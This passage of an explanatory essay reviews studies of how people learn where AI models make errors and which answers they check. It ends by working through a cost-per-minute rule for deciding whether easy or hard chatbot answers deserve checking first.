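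One example is BCG's second large experiment, reported in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024). Consultants who were not data scientists attempted three data-science tasks that AI couldn't fully automate. They wrote code to clean data, built a tool to make predictions for sports betting, and judged whether statistical results from ChatGPT were meaningful. Half of them had AI. On the coding task, according to BCG's *Pushing GenAI’s Limits to Expand Capabilities*, those with AI averaged 86% of the benchmark set by professional data scientists, 49 percentage points more than those without it.

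So AI helped a great deal on a task it couldn't complete alone. One possible reason is that faulty code often crashes or produces obvious nonsense, while a memo can overlook something in an interview without any obvious sign of the mistake. If so, how easy a mistake is to notice may matter more than which side of the frontier a task is on.

### An old frontier

The article on the first experiment appeared in March 2026, but its results describe GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model may bring any task inside the frontier. A current model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet on the first attempt. If so, a consultant who still redid every such case by hand would spend a lot of time to catch very few errors.

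The idea of a jagged frontier could be right even if this example is out of date, since the newer models in *Artificial Effort* still had trouble counting zeros.

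## The view that users can learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors

On this view, AI's uneven abilities mislead only people who don't know where it tends to fail. A landlord who has twice caught a chatbot leaving out a repair bill may start checking its sums, even though people find sums easy. AI's errors don't have to match human ones, as long as they follow a pattern that users can discover and use to decide which answers to check. Anthis and colleagues suggested this after finding that failures on easy tasks damaged an AI tool's standing less than the team had predicted.

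### Bidding for an AI tool

In their experiment, the tool attempted ten diagrams of the kind people put in slideshows and project plans, and failed on one, three or five of either the simplest or the most complex. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch and a written request, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

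For each new diagram, participants bid the most they would pay for a chance at the 50-cent reward. The software then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid, and wrote a request for the tool.

Economists call this method the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. People do best by bidding exactly what they think a try is worth, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. Suppose somebody thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success, which makes a try worth 25 cents to them on average. If they bid 35 cents and the price is 30, they overpay by 5 cents. If they bid 15 cents and the price is 20, they miss a chance to gain 5 cents.

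| What participants had seen | Mean bid |
|---|---|
| One failure | $0.27 |
| Three failures | $0.24 |
| Five failures | $0.21 |
| Failures on the simplest diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on the most complex diagrams | $0.25 |

Bids fell significantly with each increase in the number of failures. The difference between simple and complex failures was not significant (p = 0.161), with a rough 95% interval from 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 3 cents in the expected one. Since two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, the experiment doesn't rule out that failing on simple diagrams matters about as much.

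Even the number of failures had little effect on participants' bids. If the tool had kept performing as it did in the demonstration, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, but bids were only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good request, which would have kept bids low however well the tool had done.

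The statistically significant difference on the questionnaire was that people who had seen simple failures lost 0.09 points more confidence in AI (p = 0.036). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence that beliefs changed is also weak.

Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five simple failures bid significantly less than those who had seen five complex ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI news more often and had seen the same simple failures. People who follow the news may already have heard that AI can fail at trivial things, and so learned part of the pattern second-hand. But this was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and it may overstate the statistical significance if the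 researchers counted each person's several bids as independent evidence.

### Why the average bid can't show learning

Participants bid on eight new diagrams, two of them simple, two complex and four in between. Three hypothetical participants each saw five failures. The first noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams, and bids 5 cents on those, 45 cents on complex ones and 25 cents on the rest. The second saw it fail on complex diagrams, and bids 45 cents on simple ones, 5 cents on complex ones and 25 cents on the rest. The third noticed only that it fails half the time, and bids 25 cents on everything. All three bid 25 cents on average.

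We would therefore expect similar averages whether everybody had learned where the tool fails or nobody had. A better test would compare each group's bids on simple diagrams with its bids on complex ones.

The bids don't measure checking either, because participants saw the results of their requests only at the end of the study and weren't rewarded for spotting faulty diagrams.

### Expected patterns and clear patterns

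Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. It is *aligned* if it matches what the user already expected, and *clear* if the user is confident about what the tool can and can't do. Their example is a calculator, which people rely on without hesitation because they know what to expect of it, even though no human has abilities like that.

Users recognize an aligned pattern of errors after only a few examples. They can also learn an unexpected pattern and come to expect it, but this takes more experience unless the pattern is very easy to notice. People would then start out with human projection when they use a new tool, but it would matter less as they got to know the tool.

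In the diagram experiment, the researchers wanted the pattern to be easy to detect, so they showed participants the diagrams in order of increasing or decreasing complexity. Participants in the group with failures on the five simple diagrams saw five failures in a row and five successes in a row, then a summary of the results. A chatbot user is more likely to encounter errors weeks apart, on unrelated subjects, without anyone keeping count.

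Both groups saw equally clear patterns, so the experiment couldn't test whether clarity matters. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which failures would either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a label, or occur at random. They expect an unclear pattern to discourage people more than an unexpected one.

### Learning to distrust blue squares

An older experiment gives better evidence that people can learn a pattern of errors unlike any human's. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game with an AI partner called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. Its errors depended on visible features, so it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to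 do the task themselves.

For each object, a player could accept Marvin's label, winning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no reward. A player who accepts every label earns nothing on average, because 80 wins of 4 cents cancel 20 losses of 16 cents. A player who has learned to accept every label except those on blue squares earns $3.20 per hundred objects.

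Players learned the pattern of errors, and their scores rose and then levelled off. They learned more easily when the pattern involved fewer features and had no random exceptions. They can't have relied on ideas about what people find difficult, because nobody starts out expecting AI to have trouble with blue squares.

However, they got a verdict after every object. The participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" condition did too, and most of them found the best way to divide work between people and AI.

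### Five conversations with a misleading assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such verdicts. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

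In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, the student had answered it correctly with great confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

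| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong if they learned the correct answers, but its record made no significant difference if they didn't. The third experiment is the most convincing because it assigned students to the two conditions at random, whereas the first two took place at different times.

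Students in the second experiment were partly aware of the errors. They rated the always-wrong assistant as making mistakes somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were just as likely to adopt the always-wrong assistant's final answer.

This should have been easy to learn, because the assistant was at first either always right or always wrong, so students had only to learn how reliable it was overall. Learning a jagged frontier is harder, because users have to work out which kinds of question a model gets wrong. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade the students, they had only five short conversations to learn from, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas an ordinary user can get feedback by checking answers.

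Even with feedback, learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, 61% of students adopted the answer of an assistant they had just seen get all four questions wrong. Biswas and colleagues also found that people who learned the correct answer on every trial adjusted their expectations too little.

Seeing more of a model's output may not help users learn its pattern of errors. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted how a chatbot would behave, and their predictions got worse after they read its replies. Their predictions improved when they could see a display based on the model's internal activity. The study concerned the chatbot's behaviour, not whether its answers were correct.

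### Learning only from the errors that come to light

Outside experiments, only some errors are easy to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the other defects, while remaining confident in their work.

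The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully. Another had stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. If both habits are common, people learn from experience about the failures they notice, but come to believe that checking is unnecessary after long stretches without a noticeable failure.

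Checking by apparent difficulty makes this worse. Suppose the landlord checks every legal analysis for a year and never checks a sum. By December the landlord has found a dozen legal errors and no arithmetic ones. The landlord takes this as confirmation that the chatbot is good at sums, but would have the same record even if a tenth of the sums were wrong. Only an occasional check of the answers that seem easy, or an error that comes to light some other way, could correct this belief.

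Even somebody who does check easy answers may need many checks to find a weakness. If a model gets a share $e$ of some kind of question wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ checked answers is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, a user needs to check five answers if half are wrong, 59 if one in twenty is wrong, and 299 if one in a hundred is wrong. Users therefore take longer to discover a model's remaining weak spots as it improves, though missing them also does less harm.

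A change in habits doesn't show that people have learned the pattern of errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that more experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, give it more autonomy. They may have learned which tasks the agent handles well, or they may have grown used to it, and the agent has also been improving.

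### Teaching people where a model fails

If users are slow to learn a model's errors from experience, someone could tell them where it fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating its failures.

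On elementary mathematics, where people who project human difficulty onto AI would expect few errors, accuracy rose from 60% to 92%. But it fell in four subjects, including moral scenarios, where it dropped from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The study had no untaught group, so it is unclear how much people improve just by seeing the questions twice.

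People can know that a model will probably fail without knowing the right answer themselves. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues taught participants similar descriptions, but this didn't make the participants' AI-assisted answers to exam questions more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may correctly expect the model to fail and still use its answer because they can't solve the problem.

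Teaching users a model's errors also requires that the errors fall into a few recognizable groups. The researchers measure this with *coverage*, the share of a model's errors that fit a given description. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, and looked for skills on which the model got at least a third of the problems wrong. They left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, which covered 11.2%.

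Knowing GPT-4o's one weak skill would not have warned a user about the other 89% of its errors in that count. Sorting the problems another way might reveal more patterns. Still, the comparison suggests that users may have fewer patterns to learn with a better model, because more of its errors are scattered among problems it usually gets right.

### When an update changes the pattern

What users learn about a model's errors applies to that model and may not carry over to an updated version. Halfway through the game with Marvin, after 75 of 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a version that made errors only where the old one had, and they did better than players who got no update. Others got a version that made errors in new places, and they did worse than players who got no update.

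An update can lower a player's earnings even if Marvin makes fewer errors than before. Suppose a player has learned not to accept Marvin's labels for the 20 objects in every hundred that it gets wrong. In an extreme case, the new version gets those 20 right but gets 15 others wrong. Until the player notices, they still accept the other 80 labels, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong, and their earnings drop from $3.20 to 20 cents per hundred objects.

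To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of simple prediction programs on data about criminal reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, giving the second program in each pair more data. The second was always more accurate overall, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The first programs had learned from only 200 examples, so the figures may not be a good guide to updates to today's chatbots. They do show that an update can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that the earlier version got right.

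Marvin's partners recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors, because after every object they still saw whether they had been right to trust Marvin. A landlord whose chatbot changes overnight gets no such feedback. They might keep checking sums, which the new model gets right, and keep accepting lease summaries, which the old model got right but the new one gets wrong.

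## Do people check easy answers less?

Two of the rival accounts make opposite predictions. If people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, the landlord will skip checking the sum. The landlord will skip the legal analysis instead if people avoid checks that take more effort.

Most of the evidence is about what people say they do. Logs of what they actually do are more direct, but they seldom show how hard the task seemed. (This account does not draw on a 2024 study in Nature by Zhou and others, which bears directly on the subject.)

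### Simple tasks that people hand to AI

People ask AI even for easy answers, which they might then not check. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone said they would use a chatbot to add 27 and 56, but more than a fifth of people did when one was available. The paper's three studies had 2,691 participants and used 24 short tasks in pairs. For example, the easy version of a task might ask for one Olympic medalist and the difficult version for five. People could do any of the tasks without help in under five minutes.

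In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks, with a chatbot just below the answer box. A separate group said whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI.

| | Easy versions | Difficult versions |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would use AI | 20% | 46% |
| Used AI | 38% | 57% |

The people who made the predictions didn't do the tasks, so the gap doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own habits. Having the chatbot on the same page may also have encouraged people to try it.

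In the second study, easy tasks took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Across all tasks, people had expected AI to save them about 56 seconds, but it saved about 7, which was not statistically significant. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average.

In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Yu and colleagues measured this straight away, so the difference may be inertia that wears off within the hour.

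These figures measure whether participants used AI, not whether they checked its output. Participants counted as using AI if they entered a single prompt, even if they ignored the reply. Some did the task themselves and then used the chatbot to check their own answer.

The timings do suggest a reason to leave easy answers unchecked. The obvious way to check that 27 and 56 make 83 is to add them, but then the user has done the work they gave the AI and taken longer than if they had never asked. People who use AI for simple tasks because they think it is quicker therefore have a motive to accept the answer without checking it.

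In this experiment, people who checked easy answers less would have missed few errors, because there were few to find. Before comparing times, the researchers removed wrong and poor answers, which made up 2.3% of those produced with AI and 4.7% of those produced without it.

### What people say they check

In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of ChatGPT users said they always verified its answers. Another 51% said they verified only some, such as those that seemed wrong, mattered more or lay beyond their own knowledge. Several said they didn't check simple facts or general knowledge. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in an unfamiliar field, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and shopping decisions.

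Apparent difficulty may explain this, but it is hard to separate from the other reasons because complex questions are often important too, and people usually know less about them. A simple fact that someone looks up out of curiosity is both easy and unimportant. So the survey doesn't show whether the landlord would check a simple sum that decided a claim for thousands of dollars.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also gives a reason to be careful with self-reports, because some participants who said they always verified ChatGPT's output also admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of a summary as something that needs checking, and a question about "verifying information" wouldn't necessarily bring summaries to mind.

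In a larger survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week about particular tasks instead of general habits. Participants gave 936 examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking here included setting goals and rewriting prompts as well as checking, but comparing the output with other sources was one of the most common forms.

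Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task ($A$), in their own ability to do it without AI ($S$), and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output ($E$). All three were significantly related to whether they reported thinking critically. In the fitted model, the log-odds of doing so change by

$$-0.69\,\Delta A + 0.26\,\Delta S + 0.31\,\Delta E$$

where $\Delta$ means the difference in a rating between two tasks. One extra point of confidence in the AI halves the odds. One extra point of confidence in oneself raises them by about 30%, and one extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raises them by about 36%.

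An easy task will probably raise all three ratings, so the result is more ambiguous than it looks. Suppose someone has a 59% chance of thinking critically about a hard task. If an easier task raises only their confidence in the AI, by one point, the chance drops to about 42%. If it raises all three ratings by one point, the chance drops only to about 56%. Whether people give easy answers less thought would then depend on whether ease raises their confidence in the AI more than their confidence in themselves. Lee and colleagues didn't ask how hard each task was, so the survey can't settle this. They did compare creating something, finding information and getting advice, and found no significant difference between them. The model also describes only associations, and thinking critically may itself make people more confident in their own judgment.

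The comments support both rival accounts. Fifty-five participants described tasks as too trivial to need critical thinking. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, knew it could do that, and didn't think about it further. But 58 described trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 said they lacked the time. Potential harm was a more common theme, with 116 participants giving it as a reason to think critically. One was a pharmacist who double-checked documents for a professional review because an error could lead to suspension. These counts show what people chose to write about, so they are a poor measure of how often each reason applies.

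People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, have linked checking to difficulty more explicitly. In *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou from the one in Nature), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Participants expected easier tasks to need fewer confirmations. One wanted frequent checks on an elaborate task like planning a trip, but only a final check on adding groceries to a cart. The agents often failed at the cart task, and the errors frustrated people who had thought it simple.

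Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the full worry, because users wanted to check an easy-looking task less and the AI often got it wrong. But participants only described their preferences, and the software decided when to ask them for confirmation. Groceries also matter less than a trip, so low stakes could explain the preference as well as ease does. The frustrated participants had evidently noticed the errors, while the worry is about errors that people miss.

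### What logs record

None of the studies reviewed here recorded both people's checks on real tasks and how hard each task seemed to them. The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues recorded every link and search, but all its questions were hard. Other logs cover ordinary use but can be interpreted in more ways.

The lowest rates of checking come from web search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page with links to its sources.

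| What people did next | Page with AI Overview | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | |
| Opened a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People almost never opened a source, though one was usually a click away. But many of these searches may not have needed a check. People who doubted the summary could also have opened an ordinary result or searched again, and the logs don't record why people did either.

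The closest measure of difficulty in these data is the length of the search. People who typed longer searches were slightly more likely to open a result when the page had an AI Overview, and slightly less likely to when it didn't. The estimates imply that, on pages with an Overview, ten extra words raised the odds by about 10%. If longer searches are harder questions, this is weak evidence that people look further when a question is hard. But a long search may just be more specific, typed by someone who wants a particular page.

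A click is an unreliable sign of checking, even when it leads to the evidence. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, released logs of more than 250,000 questions that people put to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. The logs show when a user opens the excerpt that supports a claim or follows a link to a paper. Haddad and colleagues treat following a link to a paper as a measure of success, because users who did so were more likely to return. But a scientist who opens a cited paper may doubt the claim or may want to read the paper for its own sake. More experienced users engaged more with the citations, which could also reflect either growing caution or growing interest.

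Logs of AI agents seem to contradict the surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its Claude models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If involvement meant checking, people would be checking easier tasks more often.

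Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, which is close to the view that people check least when checking takes the most effort. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who generally give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, so they were still watching to some extent.

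Neither figure counts checks, though. Claude Code asks users by default to approve each action. These approvals are the closest thing to code review in the logs, but a programmer can approve a change without reading it. Someone who interrupts may want to correct a mistake, or may only be tired of waiting. Claude also judged how complex the tasks were, and its judgment may differ from the user's. No study discussed here measured how closely programmers read AI-written code for easy and hard changes.

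The evidence that people check easy answers less is therefore mainly self-reported. The logs show that people rarely open sources in web search, but not that they open them less often for easy questions.

### Errors that people notice without checking

Even if people do check easy answers less, they may not miss many errors. Nobody needs to look anything up to see that black and white don't make green. When Papenmeier and colleagues had people judge labels on easy sentences, the participants caught nearly all the wrong ones just by reading them. Noticing errors is also common in everyday use. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people surveyed said they had come across false or inaccurate chatbot answers in the previous 30 days. (A survey can count only the errors people noticed, so it can't tell us what share they caught.)

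This is a strong objection when users read the answer and already know the right one. But people can find a task easy without knowing the answer to it. One of the sums in the experiments by Yu and colleagues was

$$27 + 56 + 32 + 76 + 189 + 672 + 328$$

The total is 1,380. If a chatbot left out the 32, it would give 1,348, which looks just as plausible. Almost any adult could find the mistake by adding the numbers, but hardly anyone would notice it just by reading the answer. The same is true of the landlord's repair bills. A total of 138 would probably stand out, so people may catch large errors in easy sums and miss moderate ones.

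Users may also only skim an answer if it is long. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Claude produced something like a document, code or an app in about an eighth of them. Users in those conversations gave more detailed instructions, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Perhaps they saw no reason to question work that looked finished. They may also have tested the code elsewhere or compared the document with what they already knew, neither of which would appear in the logs.

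When a task looks hard, people may check the work and still miss an error in an easy step. Suppose the landlord's legal analysis says that a 60-day notice given on March 15 runs out on May 24, when the correct date is May 14. A landlord who spends the available half hour on the hardest question, whether the clause would hold up in court, may copy the wrong date into a letter because counting the days seems too simple to need checking.

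Agents make this more likely because they take many simple steps. Zhou and colleagues note that agent tasks often take 30 steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 26% of 30-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. A user who thinks every step is too trivial to check will pass on the faulty work unless the mistake shows in the final result. Participants also had trouble finding errors in long logs of the agent's actions.

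Users who notice something odd don't always follow it up. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an agent that used the web for them. They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at adding a pizza to a shopping cart, and in five of ten and ten of twelve completed attempts at two other tasks. Some participants had concerns about how the agent was working but decided not to verify it. One saw that it had strayed from the official website. Another read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this was true.

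The objection is therefore strongest for short answers to questions that users could have answered from memory. Yu and colleagues found that people do ask AI such questions, so the objection probably covers a fair number of easy errors. It applies much less to sums, dates and other details that are simple to work out but that people don't know from memory.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

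In ordinary use, questions that look hard often take longer to check, and the AI may be more likely to get them wrong. Researchers would have to vary apparent difficulty, checking time and the chance of an error separately to find out which affects checking, and no study discussed here did so.

Participants in such an experiment could receive 40 problems with an AI's answer to each, and earn money for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A button beside each answer would reveal the correct solution after a delay. The researchers would then vary three things:

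- how hard the problem looks, by using problems that people in a pilot test failed equally often but rated as very different in difficulty;
- how often the AI is wrong, for instance 5% or 25% of the time, with errors more common on easy-looking problems for some participants and on hard-looking ones for others;
- how much a check costs, by setting the delay at random to 5 or 40 seconds.

The button matters because it removes the usual link between how hard a problem looks and how much effort it takes to check the answer. Checking could take 5 seconds for a problem that looks hard and 40 seconds for one that looks easy.

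The four accounts of the user would predict different results:

| Account | What should happen to checking |
|---|---|
| People project human difficulty onto AI | They check hard-looking answers more, even when the delay is the same |
| People avoid effort | They check more when the delay is short, however hard the problem looks |
| People trust too widely after good answers | They check less after seeing right answers to related problems |
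| People learn where the AI fails | They gradually check more on whichever problems this AI gets wrong |

More than one of these could be true, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it exists. In ordinary life, easy answers tend to be quicker to check. If raising the time a check takes from 5 seconds to 40 reduced checking far more than a hard appearance increased it, people would probably check easy answers more. If appearance had the larger effect, the worry that people check easy answers less would have much better support.

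The same design could test whether people notice easy errors without pressing the button. A participant who rejects a wrong answer without pressing it has either noticed the error or guessed. The rate at which participants reject right answers without pressing it would give an estimate of how often they guess. Showing some answers on their own and others inside a page of text would reveal how much people miss when they skim.

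Researchers would need many participants to measure uncaught errors well. At an error rate of 5%, someone who sees 40 answers gets only two wrong ones, and may check both. Decisions to check are easier to study because participants make one for every answer. Asking people how likely each answer is to be wrong might prompt them to check, so researchers should ask only half of the participants and see whether the other half behave differently.

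## When is checking the hard answers first a mistake?

Checking the hard answers first is a mistake only if spending the same time on the easy ones would prevent more harm. That depends on how often each kind of answer is wrong, how long a check takes, how likely it is to find an error, and how much damage an uncaught error does.

### A rule for limited time

Take one kind of answer, such as sums. Let $p$ be the share that are wrong, $d$ the chance that a check finds the error in a wrong answer, $L$ the harm an uncaught error does, and $c$ the minutes a check takes. A check prevents harm only if the answer is wrong and the check finds the error, so on average it prevents $pdL$. The harm prevented per minute is

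$$V = \frac{pdL}{c}$$

A user who can't check everything should start with the kind of answer that has the highest $V$, and move to the next highest when those run out. If the user spends a minute on a lower-$V$ kind while higher-$V$ answers remain unchecked, moving that minute to the higher-$V$ answers would prevent more harm in the same total time.

This argument treats checking time as freely divisible. Someone with seven minutes left can't finish a ten-minute check, and may do better with a shorter check further down the order. The formula also leaves out the harm from mistaken checks, such as when a user rejects a right answer.

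For easy answers (E) and hard ones (H), checking the hard ones first is the better policy if

$$\frac{p_H}{p_E} \times \frac{d_H}{d_E} \times \frac{L_H}{L_E} > \frac{c_H}{c_E}$$

Checking the hard answers first is a mistake only when checking the easy ones would prevent more harm in the same amount of time. Difficulty is a good guide if hard answers are wrong much more often, do much more harm when wrong, and take only a little longer to check. ChatGPT 3.5 missed about a fifth of school mathematics problems at every level, so its error rates gave no reason to start with the hard ones, though greater harm from errors on those problems still could have.

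The order of checking hardly matters when there is only one easy answer and one hard one. A landlord with half an hour can re-add six repair bills in a minute and still have 29 minutes to check the lease clause. The order matters more when there are many easy answers.

### An hour and a hundred answers

Suppose a property manager has a hundred chatbot answers and an hour to check them. The numbers are invented:

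| | Easy answers | Hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 80 | 20 |
| Error rate ($p$) | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that a check finds an error ($d$) | 95% | 50% |
| Minutes per check ($c$) | 1 | 10 |
| Expected errors | 4 | 2 |
| Expected errors caught if the whole hour goes here | 2.85 | 0.3 |

The hour is enough to check 60 easy answers or six hard ones. Checking only hard answers catches 0.3 of the six expected errors, while checking only easy ones catches 2.85, or 9.5 times as many. If all errors do equal harm, it is better to check the easy answers first.

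This manager would be right to expect more errors in the hard answers, which are wrong twice as often as the easy ones. But a hard answer takes ten times as long to check, and the check is only about half as likely to find an error that is there. Most of the 9.5-fold advantage of checking easy answers comes from the difference in time. If a hard check also took one minute, checking the hard answers first would be slightly better.

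The harm an error would do can also reverse the order of checking. If an error in a repair total costs $50, the manager should check the hard answers first if an error in one of them costs more than $475. A misread lease could plausibly cost that much, so the landlord who checks the legal analysis first may be choosing sensibly, even though the sum is quicker to check.

The order would also reverse if the easy answers were very rarely wrong. The break-even error rate is the one at which an easy check prevents as much harm per minute as a hard check:

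$$\frac{p_E \times 0.95}{1} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_E \approx 0.53\%$$

Checking hard answers first is wasteful when a chatbot gets one easy answer in twenty wrong. If it got only one easy answer in a thousand wrong, the habit would be sensible, because a minute spent on hard answers would catch about five times as many errors as a minute spent on easy ones.

The rule applies to individual checks, and one answer may allow several. Suppose a one-minute search to see whether a cited court case exists would find a fifth of the errors in the hard answers. It would catch 0.02 errors a minute, compared with 0.005 for the full ten-minute check. Twenty searches would catch 0.4 errors in 20 minutes, while full checks would catch 0.3 in an hour. The manager should therefore run the search on every hard answer before fully checking any of them, but still check the easy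 answers first.

### Knowing that easy answers are safe

Users seldom know $p$, and a low error rate is very hard to confirm by experience because doing so takes many checks, as does finding a rare weakness. Under the statistical "rule of three", a user who finds no errors in $n$ checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

To show that the error rate is probably below 0.53%, the manager would therefore need to check about 570 easy answers without finding an error, which would take nine and a half hours. The number rises to about 600 if the checks miss one error in twenty. A user who has checked 30 sums and never found a mistake has shown only that the rate is probably below 10%.

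An hour of checking can often show that easy answers need checking, while showing that they don't takes more than a working day. If the true error rate is 5%, the manager has about a 78% chance of finding at least two errors in the first 60 checks. If the rate were at the break-even point, the manager would find two or more less than 4% of the time.

Requiring 95% confidence may be too strict for somebody who only has to decide how to spend the next hour, because a best guess is enough for that. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and after $n$ checks without an error, the estimated rate is $1/(n+2)$. This estimate falls to the break-even rate after about 190 checks. Someone with good reason to think a model is reliable at sums could stop sooner. But a user who has checked no sums is relying entirely on that prior opinion, which may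 come from how easy sums are for people.

The manager also learns little from the hard answers. If each of six full checks has a 5% chance of finding an error, all six will find nothing 74% of the time. After an hour of careful checking, the manager will probably conclude that the chatbot does well even on hard questions, though about six errors remain in the pile.

### Checking some easy answers at random

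A simple remedy is to set aside part of the checking time for easy answers picked at random. Suppose the manager gets a similar pile every week and spends ten minutes of each hour on ten random easy answers. These replace one hard check, which would have caught 0.05 errors on average. If 5% of the easy answers are wrong, the ten easy checks catch an average of 0.475 errors. Even if the easy answers turn out to be almost all correct, the manager has given up very little, and after six weeks has a record of 60 easy checks.

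The sample has to be random because people would otherwise pick answers using the same impressions that the sample should test. If the manager checks only totals that look odd, the sample will overstate how often totals are wrong, and it will miss the plausible ones. A random sample is as likely to include those as any others. The manager can number the answers and use a spreadsheet to pick them at random.

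Random checks can still miss errors that cluster. The chatbot might add ordinary bills perfectly but go wrong whenever a bill includes a refund. If only two of the 80 easy answers involve refunds, a random sample of ten will include neither about three times in four. Sorting the answers into groups and sampling from each would help, but each group would then need many checks of its own before anyone could call it safe. A new version of the model can also make the record of past checks out of date.

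The landlord with six repair bills has too few answers to sample. A company can pool the checks of everyone who uses the same tool for the same work, but a private user has to rely on someone else's count of errors.

### Why an average score is a poor substitute

The counts most people can find are benchmark scores, which developers and testers publish for each model. In the working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that these scores can mislead even when they are correct. He recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that organizations can reweight the results for their own work. Suppose a model gets 1% of sums and 12% of legal questions wrong. An office that asks it four sums for every legal question will see errors in 3.2% of answers, and one with the opposite mix will see them in 9.8%. A manager couldn't tell from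 either average which answers to check, but could put the two separate rates straight into the formula.

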